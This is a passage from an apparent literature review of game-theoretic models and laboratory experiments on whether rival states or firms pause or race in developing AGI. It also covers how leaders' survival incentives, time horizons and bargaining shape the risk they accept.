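Roussel and his co-authors give both states the same cost of catastrophe and leave differences in belief about it to later work. But each threshold depends only on one state's own payoffs, so we can easily work out what happens when the costs differ. In the table, the two states are equally capable, W is 1, σ is 0.1, and both states put the risk from racing at 15%.

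| Costs of catastrophe | Who races | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Both | 15% |
| 1 and 5 | Both | 15% |
| 1 and 10 | Only the state at 1 | 12.3% |
| 5 and 5 | Both or neither | 15% or 0% |
| 5 and 10 | Neither | 0% |

The state at 1 races whatever its rival does. The state at 5 would pause if its rival did, but not alone, so it races too. Both end up worse off than if both had paused. A shared pause is worth 0.5 to each, while a race is worth about 0.28 to the first and −0.33 to the second. The first would still break an agreement to pause, because racing while its rival paused would be worth 0.57.

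A rival at 10 fears catastrophe enough to pause alone, but doing so lowers the total risk only from 15% to 12.3% and cuts its own chance of a safe victory from 42.5% to 18.2%. If the same state were paired with one at 5, it would get a complete pause. In these examples, the less worried state decides how much risk both bear.

Suppose new evidence then persuades both governments that racing is more dangerous than they thought. The state at 1 joins a pause once the agreed risk, p, satisfies

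1 − e^(−10p) = 4p

which happens at about 22%. Unfortunately, the other threshold rises at the same time, from 8.9 to about 13.5. The state at 10, which would have paused alone at 15%, now races if it expects its rival to race. The pair has moved from a race by one state to a situation in which both may pause or both may race.

The second threshold rises because, in the model, a riskier race is also a faster one. B is the risk divided by σ, so at a risk of 22% a racing state beats a pausing rival 90% of the time. This link makes sense if the estimate has gone up because racing states are cutting more corners, but less sense if researchers have discovered that the same shortcuts are more dangerous than previously thought. If the speed advantage stays at its level for a 15% risk, the state at 1 joins a pause when the agreed risk reaches about 19%. The second threshold falls to 6.2, so the state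 at 10 still pauses whatever its rival does, and a shared pause is the only equilibrium. The next table compares the two assumptions at other levels of risk.

| Agreed risk | Riskier racing is faster: joins a pause above | Pauses alone above | Speed advantage fixed: joins a pause above | Pauses alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

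Under the published assumption, a higher agreed risk makes more states willing to join a pause but fewer willing to pause alone. If the speed advantage is instead fixed, a higher agreed risk makes more states willing to do either. So two governments that agree to raise their risk estimate would also need to agree on why the risk is higher.

Reducing the winner's advantage lowers both thresholds whichever assumption is right. At the original risk of 15%, the state at 1 joins a pause once W falls below about 0.77, which means the loser keeps at least 23% of the value of winning. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build the AI also lowers them, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. At a σ of 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so the state at 1 would join a pause and the state at 5 would pause alone.

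Roussel and his co-authors argue that a pause is becoming more likely because governments and the public now see the cost of losing control as higher. Their evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. It shows growing concern, but not whether people now think a catastrophe would be worse or only more likely. The model treats severity and probability as separate variables, C and p. Under the published assumption, a higher C always favours pausing, but a higher p may not.

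### Whether a shared catastrophe cancels out

A state in Roussel's model with a large enough C always stops. Tan, a finance scholar, first argued in 2025 that no cost of catastrophe, however large, would deter a state from racing. In the revised version, Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The leader, which deploys first, pays a cost I and expects

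(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

where π is the probability that the AGI is safe, V is its value, S is the share that goes to the follower, and D is the cost of catastrophe. The follower expects

SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state deploys when leading is worth more than following. The term (1 − π)D appears in both expressions, so it drops out of the comparison. The state goes first once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

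and D has no effect.

With I at 10, a 15% chance of catastrophe and nothing for the follower, each state deploys once the AGI's value, V, reaches about 12. If a state considered only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself, it would wait until V reached about 29 with D at 100, or about 188 with D at 1,000. Tan calls the range between 12 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", where states deploy although they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the harm from catastrophe, D, increases.

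Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a nuclear first strike usually survives, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In the AGI race, a state that waits is still exposed to the catastrophe its rival may cause.

The algebra is correct, but it rests on an assumption that Tan's and Roussel's models do not share. Let p₁ be the total probability of catastrophe if a state goes ahead, and p₀ the total probability if it holds back. Going ahead adds an expected loss of (p₁ − p₀) times the loss from a catastrophe. Tan assumes that if one state does not deploy, the other will deploy at the same moment and with the same risk, so p₁ − p₀ is zero. In Roussel's example, pausing lowers the total risk from 15% to 12.3% if the rival is racing, and from 12.3% to zero if the rival has already paused.

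Tan's result is close to what Roussel's model predicts for a race in which a pausing state has almost no chance of winning. If σ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, a state that pauses against a racing rival wins less than 5% of the time, so its restraint hardly reduces the risk. It then pauses alone only if C is above about 53, and this threshold grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Against a pausing rival, the threshold stays low, at about 2.2 when σ is 0.05, because the state's restraint still has a real effect on the risk.

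Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race has already begun and that the rival's acceleration is the default. That is plausible if the rival has a finished system and will launch it tomorrow whatever anyone else does, but less so if two governments are some years from AGI and considering a joint pause. In Tan's own model, safety grows with research time, so if one state's restraint delayed the first launch, the follower would face a lower chance of catastrophe and D would again affect the calculation.

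Tan gives both states the same D and leaves unequal values to future research, but unequal values would not change this result. Each state's own D appears on both sides of its comparison, so it cancels however bad that state considers catastrophe. If Tan's assumption held, differences in how bad governments consider catastrophe could not explain why one raced and the other held back. The governments would have to differ in what they hoped to gain by going first or in how well they expected to fare as the follower.

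The agreed probability would still matter a little. The threshold for going first has π in the denominator, so raising the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 50% would raise the threshold from about 12 to 20. The state would hesitate more because it would be less likely to collect the prize, not because it feared the disaster.

A larger D can even speed up the race if each state considers itself the safer developer. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI would have a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's an 80% chance. Going first then reduces the total risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 to the state if D is 100 and 100 if D is 1,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If two governments each believe their own AGI would be safer, they disagree about the probability of catastrophe from each country's AI, even if they quote the same overall figure.

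Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster (a "warning shot") would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs, for instance with liability or a shared prize. This prediction depends on the same assumption, because a disaster that made both governments more afraid could change their choices if each believed that its own restraint would reduce the danger.

### When a higher agreed probability helps

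*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, presents a model that lies between Tan's and Roussel's. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate. The first to build it gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both suffer the full loss c, which is no larger if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

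Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore brings an expected gain of

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and costs c. If the gain is larger, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If c is larger, they face a coordination game, in which they may both hold back or both accelerate. Once one country has accelerated, the other always follows, because the damage has been done and it might as well improve its chance of winning.

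RAND's c combines the probability of a catastrophe with its severity, and is the same for every country. Writing c as p × C separates the probability, p, from the severity, C. Suppose x is 0.2 and the gap between first and second place is 1, so that accelerating gains 0.3. A country with a C of 1 prefers a shared baseline only if the agreed risk is above 30%, and a country with a C of 5 only if it is above 6%. If they agree that the risk is 10%, the country with a C of 1 accelerates and the other follows. Unlike a state in Roussel's model, the other country would follow even if its C were 5,000, because it could not reduce the risk by acting alone. Raising the agreed risk to 25% would change neither country's choice. Raising it to 35% would make mutual restraint possible, although each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to.

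Abraham and colleagues write that the United States and China could cooperate if they reached a "common shared assessment" that the risks exceed the advantage of being first. The two countries would have to agree on the value of being first and the harm a catastrophe would do, as well as its probability. Abraham and colleagues add that the countries would need ways to verify each other's restraint. In a version of the model with repeated rounds and uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive, cooperation is also easier if slower development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

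These one-shot models leave out what happens after a state slows down and its rival sees it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. The developers are firms that care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, a continuing chance of a disaster that ends all profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold.

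Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If the firms are level and both race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If they pace, which means staying exactly at the safety threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no risk. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing hazard. The outcome depends on how large this effective hazard is.

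| Effective hazard | Equilibrium from level positions at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, not permanent pacing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, not unconditional racing |

When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is worth more than pacing even if the firms fully trust each other. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing, but each would race against a rival that always raced. Above 1, a firm in the lead would gain by temporarily slowing down even against such a rival, so unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium.

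In this model, a high hazard can rule out racing because a leader's restraint reduces the total danger. The hazard depends only on the most advanced firm's position, so when the leader stops at the safety threshold, both firms are safe until the follower reaches the same threshold and faces the same choice. In the RAND model, by contrast, one country's acceleration creates the whole danger no matter how far behind it is, and in Tan's model the rival is already as ready to deploy as the leader.

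Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because the greatest dangers then come late in the race and impatient firms give them little weight. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with that distance. A discount rate of 3 gives an effective hazard of 0.9, which allows either racing or pacing. A discount rate of 8 lowers the effective hazard to about 0.4, and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. (These rates are per unit of the model's time, not per year.) If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the discount rate does not affect the cut-offs or the effective hazard.

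Even a high hazard may not lead to pacing if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, because the leader would have to stop for so long that it prefers to keep racing and accept the danger. Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a firm that cheats can hide its progress and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough.

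In these models, when two governments agree on the probability of catastrophe, a higher figure makes a joint pause more likely if each believes its own restraint would lower the total risk and the figure is high enough to persuade the less worried government. A higher figure has less effect when each expects the other to proceed immediately, or when the shortcuts that raise the danger also make racing faster. None of the models tests these beliefs against how governments behave, and the experiments on laboratory races offer only indirect evidence.

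### Whether defeat is as bad as catastrophe

Much of the disagreement among these models comes down to how bad it is to lose. The same number describes this in Armstrong's model and in Roussel's. If Roussel's payoffs are rescaled so that a safe victory is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, Armstrong's enmity is

e = W / (1 + C).

A state with a winner's advantage of 1 has an enmity of 0.5 if its C is 1 and 0.1 if its C is 9. A state that hates to lose and a state that has little fear of catastrophe can have the same enmity, and in both models they would behave the same way.

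A higher value of Grieco's k raises e, even if the state's view of catastrophe stays the same. If victory is worth 100, defeat 0, and State B loses 900 in a catastrophe, its e is 0.1 when it cares only about its own gains (k = 0). At a risk of 15%, it then just meets Roussel's condition for pausing alone. At the same risk, a k of 1 raises its e to 0.27, and it pauses only if its rival does. If k is above about 1.8, it races whatever its rival does.

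Tan gives the bleakest account of defeat. He writes that the first state to build AGI would end the other's sovereignty, and that nations will prefer a slim chance of survival as leader to "the certain doom of the follower". But in his equations, defeat is much better than catastrophe, because a follower gets close to zero if its rival builds a safe AGI and loses D in a catastrophe. If defeat were as bad as catastrophe, the follower would lose D either way, and a larger D would push states to go first instead of cancelling out.

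In RAND's model, the loser still gains something because AI spreads to countries that did not invent it. Roussel's model allows anything from no advantage for the winner to winner-takes-all. Neither team measures how large the advantage would be. It would depend on whether the loser could still defend itself or catch up, and on how quickly an AI lead turned into military power, which is the condition Powell stressed.

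The answer also depends on what catastrophe means. Almost anyone who values their compatriots' lives would prefer defeat to human extinction, because a defeated people can survive, share in some of the benefits and perhaps recover. But a government might reasonably fear permanent subordination more than a severe accident from which every country recovers in a decade.

How much risk a state accepts depends heavily on how bad it considers defeat compared with catastrophe. In Roussel's model, with equal capabilities and the original assumptions about speed, a state with a C of 1 joins its rival's pause once the agreed risk reaches about 22%. A state that considers defeat exactly as bad as catastrophe keeps racing until the risk reaches about 50%. Pausing gives this state an even chance of victory, the only outcome it wants, while racing against a paused rival makes victory almost certain if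 the AI stays under control.

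## Theories of regime survival and leaders' time horizons

The models of two-state races treat each state as one person who experiences all of the state's gains and losses. But leaders make the decisions, and a leader can lose office when the country does well or keep it when the country does badly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) noted that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. He left such cases out of his model but thought them very important in practice. This difference between a leader's interests and the country's could lead a government to accept more or less AI risk than the national interest would justify, even if it agreed with its rival on the probability of catastrophe.

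### The people who keep a leader in office

*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2005; first published in 2003) sets out selectorate theory, which starts by assuming that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a US presidential election, the selectorate is the registered voters, and the winning coalition is the voters who give a candidate a majority in the Electoral College. In an autocracy, the coalition may be a few senior figures in the ruling party, the army and the security services.

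Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and contracts, or with public goods, such as national defence, which benefit everyone. Suppose an AI programme would give the leader 10,000 units of private rewards to hand out but impose an expected loss of 10 units on every citizen. A leader who needs 100 supporters to stay in power can give each of them 100 units, leaving them 90 better off. A leader who needs 10,000 supporters can give each only 1 unit, leaving them 9 worse off, and would do better to drop the programme. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) states that leaders put more emphasis on effective public policy when they need a larger winning coalition, the group of supporters who keep them in power.

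Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good, so the theory implies that leaders with large coalitions will accept less risk. But this applies mainly to disasters that a small coalition could escape or that money could make up for. No leader can compensate supporters for human extinction, so coalition size should matter much less for that risk.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008) found in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the statistical method in the original tests biased the results by leaving out relevant variables. Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Smith accepted the criticism but maintained, based on new tests, that coalition size still predicts how leaders divide spending between public and private goods. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of a small coalition often have power of their own and may keep it when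 the leader falls, which would let them restrain a reckless leader more than the theory predicts.

### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who is about to lose office may take a bet that is bad for the country. Suppose a leader is losing a war. Settling now is worth −10 to the country, but the public would then remove the leader from office. A last offensive has a 20% chance of a victory worth 20 and an 80% chance of a defeat worth −60, so its expected value to the country is −44, far worse than settling. But it gives the leader a 20% chance of staying in office instead of none, so a leader who cares only about office will order it.

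Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, after *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* by Downs and Rocke (1994). Their model depends on the leader knowing more than the voters do about how a conflict is likely to turn out. The voters' attempts to control a leader they cannot properly monitor give some leaders a reason to take risks.

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) showed that the gamble can be rational even when everyone knows the odds. In its model, an outcome between 0 and 1 determines how likely each member of the selectorate is to support the leader, who needs a majority. With 200 members, a leader has about an 8% chance of surviving an outcome of 0.4 and a 92% chance of surviving 0.6. If the leader at 0.4 instead takes an even gamble between 0.2 and 0.6, the country's average outcome is the same, but the leader's chance of survival rises to 46%.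 For a leader at 0.6, an even gamble between 0.4 and 0.8 would lower the chance of survival from 92% to 54%. The same leader would therefore seek risk when losing and avoid it when winning, without any change in temperament.

Goemans and Fey's main case is Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. German leaders knew it would probably bring the United States into the war, but they were desperate for a peace good enough to satisfy their supporters. British leaders knew how dangerous the submarines were and still would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. If the two sides saw the odds as similarly as Goemans and Fey argue, their agreement did little to reduce the danger.

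A leader who is not losing can also benefit from gambling. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) models a state with two factions, with the one in power taking most of the state's resources. Suppose war destroys 10% of what two states are disputing and each has an even chance of winning. If each state were a single actor, both would prefer any settlement giving each between 45% and 55% to war. But suppose the ruling faction has a 40% chance of keeping power in peacetime, and whichever faction is out of power receives a tenth of the state's resources. If victory would raise the ruling faction's chance of keeping power above about 52%, Powell's formula implies that it prefers war to the best settlement the other state would offer.

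These leaders stand to lose little besides their position, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the leader along with everyone else. To put this in terms of the break-even risk, let keeping office be worth 1 to the leader, losing it 0, and dying in a catastrophe −D. Suppose success with AI would secure the leader's position, and let h be the leader's chance of keeping office while holding back. The leader's break-even risk is then

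(1 − h) / (1 + D).

| Leader's chance of keeping office while holding back | Catastrophe costs only office (D = 0) | Catastrophe kills the leader (D = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.5% |

At an agreed probability of 10%, the insecure leader goes ahead if catastrophe would mean only losing office, but holds back if it would mean death. A leader who fears death can still accept more risk than the national interest justifies. State B, which considered catastrophe nine times as bad as winning safely was good, had a break-even risk of 6%, but its insecure leader would still go ahead at an agreed probability of 8%.

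The leader is again tempted to take the risk if the catastrophe seems far off. With the same twenty-year delay and 5% discount rate as in State B's case, D falls from 9 to about 3.4, and the leader enjoys office in the meantime, so the break-even risk rises from 9% to about 27%. If the leader also has only an even chance of being alive in twenty years, the break-even risk rises to about 53%. The leader can accept these higher risks without doubting the agreed probability, provided that the probability covers a period long enough to include disasters the leader does not expect to see.

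### One-party rule and elections

AI could strengthen a one-party government by making it less dependent on its citizens. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that leaders threatened by revolution can either appease potential revolutionaries with more public goods or make it harder for them to organise by restricting freedoms of assembly and information. Restriction is more attractive to governments with revenue that requires little work from the population, such as oil income or foreign aid. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith do not discuss AI, but an economy that ran largely on AI labour might provide such revenue. By their reasoning, an autocrat would then gain more from AI than growth in national income.

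The same technology could threaten the party or its leader. Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI project could build an AI workforce loyal to one person and use it to seize power. A party leader might welcome such a workforce, but other members of the winning coalition would have reason to fear it, since the leader might no longer need them. The leader would also have to worry that someone else would control it first.

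If holding back leaves a leader a 90% chance of keeping power and successful AI would leave only 60%, a leader who cares only about power should hold back even if the risk of catastrophe is zero. If the two figures are reversed and D is 9, the leader should accept a risk of up to about 3%. Whether AI would support or weaken a ruling party depends on how that party keeps power. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) used selectorate theory to study why some Communist regimes collapsed while others survived, and treated the basis of their rule as changing over time. A party that relies on rapid growth would have more to lose by forgoing AI than one that relies mainly on controlling information. The latter might see more danger in AI because it spreads information.

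Elected leaders face similarly mixed incentives. A government that expects to lose the next election might gain votes from an AI boom or a visible lead over a foreign rival, while much of the danger would come after its term. A growth target strengthens this incentive if it covers only the next few years and leaves out the risk. But if successful AI development put many people out of work before the election, the government could lose office. In selectorate theory, donors have influence if their money helps to win votes. Donors who invest in AI companies may want faster development, while others may want job protection or stricter safety rules, so using the theory to predict how donations would affect policy requires evidence on who gives and what they ask for.

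AI could also make democracies harder to govern. Fearon argues that social media has already helped create rival accounts of reality in more democratic countries and made people there less willing to trust anyone. He expects AI to worsen both problems. An elected government might therefore fear AI's political effects for some of the same reasons as the ruling party in a one-party state, although the latter can censor more freely.

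The two systems may differ more in what happens to leaders who lose office than in how much leaders want to keep it. A defeated president usually retires, while a deposed autocrat may face exile, prison or death. If D is 9 and holding back leaves a leader an even chance of keeping office, the break-even risk is 5% when losing office is worth 0 and 20% when it is worth −3. But leaders under one-party rule do not always face such punishment when they leave office. China's two leaders before Xi Jinping, for example, retired.

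Time in office may also matter. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find in *Political Life Cycles* that among leaders with coalitions of the same size, those who have ruled longer provide fewer public goods. If that pattern extends to AI safety, a long-serving leader would give less weight than a new leader to the harm a catastrophe would do to the country. Term limits prevent US presidents from staying in office for long, but they also set a date after which someone else must deal with the consequences of a president's decisions. Knowing only that one state is a democracy and the other has a single ruling party is not enough to tell which would accept more AI risk.

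### Patience and hard bargaining

A short time horizon can make leaders reckless about distant dangers, but two patient governments would not necessarily find it easy to agree to slow down. Patience does help them keep an agreement, because each side can respond to cheating by cheating too, and the loss of future cooperation deters states that care about the future. The pacing developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model also benefited from patience, but they did not have to negotiate over terms.

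Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that patience makes agreeing harder. Many agreements are usually possible, and each state prefers some to others. A limit on AI could apply to the largest data centres, the most capable models or military uses, and it might preserve the leading state's advantage or let its rival catch up. The longer the terms will last, and the more the states care about later years, the more each can gain by holding out for better terms.

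In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals, and each waits for the other to give in. If they do not agree at once, the average time until they do is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are the first state's yearly shares under its better and worse deals, r is the discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses every year without a deal. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0 and both costs are 5. At a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year, and the states agree within that year about 63% of the time. At a discount rate of 2%, the formula gives an average delay of five years, and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to about 18%.

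Fearon stressed that these are the longest delays the model allows and that states agree sooner in other equilibria. States that can compromise may also settle sooner, though this remains uncertain in bargaining theory. Fearon thought the argument helped explain the arms competition of the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had good reason to expect decades of dealing with each other.

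A higher agreed probability of AI catastrophe should shorten the delay, because each year without a deal carries more expected harm. If both costs in Fearon's example rose from 5 to 10, the average delay at a 10% discount rate would fall to six months. But the costs need not rise equally if one government considers catastrophe worse than the other does.

In another version of the model, each state knows how much it loses each year without a deal, but knows only that the other's yearly loss is between 1 and 2. At a discount rate of 10%, a state that loses 1.8 a year gives in after about a year, while one that loses 1.2 holds out for about 11 years. The government that fears catastrophe less is therefore likely to get better terms, which gives a more fearful government a reason to hide its fear.

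Fearon found that states settle faster when the gains from cooperation are short-lived, because they have less to win by holding out. Two patient governments might therefore agree more quickly on a six-month pause than on permanent limits, even if both thought permanent limits were safer.

### When waiting looks dangerous

Patient governments also look ahead to shifts in power, which can make them unwilling to wait. Fearon (1995) argued that a declining state may start a preventive war because its rival cannot commit to restraint later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides can see an agreement that would leave them better off, but at least one would have an incentive to break it.

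Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they fight, each loses 2 and the winner takes the whole stream. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2, or 5. Next year its chance will drop to 40% and stay there. War will then be worth only 2 to it, so the rising state will need to offer it only 20% of each year's value to avoid war. Even if the rising state gave up its whole share this year, waiting would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8, to the declining state. The declining state therefore attacks, even though the war destroys 4 of the 10 units the two could have shared.

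The states in this example agree completely about their chances of winning. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, though it does not expect the rival to attack. He thought Germany's leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was strong enough to do as it liked.

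Impatience removes the motive for war in the example. If the declining state valued next year's share at only half of this year's, the whole stream would be worth 2 to it and fighting now would be worth −0.6, so it would accept its decline. Powell reaches a similar result by assuming that war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If that fraction is a fifth, a sufficiently patient state attacks when it expects its chance of victory to fall by more than 25 percentage points. He shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war, including those in which each side fears the other will strike first.

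The historical record suggests that such wars are rarer than the theory implies, and short time horizons may be one reason. In a 2017 post on the blog The Page 99 Test, the political scientist David Edelstein described the "now-or-later dilemmas" of the 1920s, when Britain could try to constrain Germany at once or wait. Britain was preoccupied with immediate economic problems, and the two countries cooperated more than anyone might have expected. In his book *Over the Horizon*, Edelstein argues more broadly that leaders who focus on the near future often cooperate with rising powers. In *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, a review for the Modern War Institute, Albert Wolf found the argument convincing but objected that Edelstein gives no way to measure a leader's time horizon. Without such a measure, scholars can easily call leaders short-sighted simply because they cooperated.

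A pause in AI development could create the same difficulty without anyone considering war. The leading state may fear that its rival will catch up during the pause and then stop keeping its promises, while the trailing state may fear that the leader will use the pause to prepare a final sprint. Repeated dealings normally discourage cheating because the victim can retaliate, but Fearon noted that they cannot do so when the first betrayal permanently eliminates the victim. If defeat in the AI race were that final, even patient states would have trouble trusting each other.

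Writers who start from Fearon's theory disagree about whether defeat would be final. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his 1995 article to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Fearon is much less alarmed in his chapter on AI. He argues that nuclear weapons would still protect the state that came second, because the winner would need either a first strike that reliably destroyed its rival's weapons or a near-perfect defence. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test under real conditions, and the rival could add decoys or move its weapons. The rival could also get around a missile defence by smuggling bombs into the winner's territory. North Korea, with 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, is already quite secure against invasion.

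If Fearon is right, the winner's advantage is smaller than Tan's model of the AI race suggests, and a nuclear-armed state can accept less AI risk without endangering its survival. His argument is persuasive on invasion but covers only part of what a government might fear. He accepts that advanced AI could help a state seize or defend less vital territory, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter. Nuclear weapons also can't stop a leader from losing office in a coup or an election after the country falls behind.

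Leaders may also act on a mistaken view of what AI can do. Karl Mueller, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe about AI than on its actual capabilities. Leaders who believe that falling behind would threaten their state's survival could consider attacking a rival's AI programme, even if their state would have remained safe. Mueller adds that China's leaders might instead be content to let the United States develop the technology first and then put it to better use.

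### A leader's remaining years

For an ageing leader, the time horizon may be a matter of life expectancy. Bostrom's formula for years of life also works for one person. Suppose successful AI would add 20 years to a leader's life and a catastrophe would end it at once. A leader with n years left gains from going ahead if the probability of catastrophe is below

20 / (n + 20).

A leader with 40 years left to live breaks even at a 33% risk of catastrophe, like the average person in Bostrom's model, but one with 10 years left breaks even at 67%. If the two led rival states and agreed that the risk was 50%, the older leader would gain from going ahead with AI and the younger would gain from holding back.

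The calculation shows how far leaders' personal interests could diverge, but few people would use it to explain what governments do. It leaves out everything a leader might care about besides staying alive, including children, country and reputation. It also assumes that treatments arrive in time, and the leader with 10 years left could expect little from treatments that took 15 years to develop. Leaders also need officials, generals and party colleagues to carry out their decisions, and many of these people are younger and have more years to lose. A leader's age might still affect a decision at the margin, but showing this would require evidence of how older and younger leaders have behaved.

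## Experiments on racing, shared disasters and relative gains

Laboratory experimenters can tell every player the same probability of disaster, set the payoffs and see who takes the risk. These experiments are the closest available test of how people who agree on the probability of a disaster decide how much risk to accept. Most players are students or online volunteers with a few pounds or euros at stake, so the results apply to governments only by analogy.

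### A race in which only the winner is at risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online volunteers played rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both played safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

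Unsafe choices put the winner's money at risk. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in every round had a 60% chance of losing everything earned in the race, and one who had played unsafe in half of them had a 30% chance. Players who came second kept their small earnings however often they had played unsafe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's attitude to risk to predict unsafe choices. To measure that attitude, they asked each player to pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. About 340 people completed the experiment, and neither prediction held. Players chose unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not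 significantly predict their unsafe choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group that faced a maximum risk of 10%, and its players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. The difference from earlier results is hard to interpret because this group played months later and was about 69% South African, compared with 23% for the group that faced a 60% risk. With controls for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

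The payoffs may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length under the rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a safe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

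When the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, two players who always played safe would earn far more than two who never did. But one unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always played safe, and it added only 7 to 10 percentage points of risk. Each player therefore had a strong reason to be slightly less careful than the other, whatever the maximum risk.

Players made more than one unsafe choice, though. A winner who had played unsafe as often as the average player would lose everything about a third of the time when the maximum was 60%, and about half the time when it was 90%. If each player had a fixed limit on acceptable risk, they would have made fewer unsafe choices at 90% to stay within it.

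Fernández Domingos and Han also found that the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. Falling behind seemed to matter too, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one of the two fullest statistical models and by about a quarter in the other. Only the larger figure was statistically significant. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with those in the lead more likely to play unsafe again.

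The researchers had not registered these analyses in advance, so the findings need to be tested again. They fit earlier tournament experiments, reviewed by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. A leader who "gambles for resurrection", taking a large risk because they are otherwise likely to lose power, faces similar incentives.

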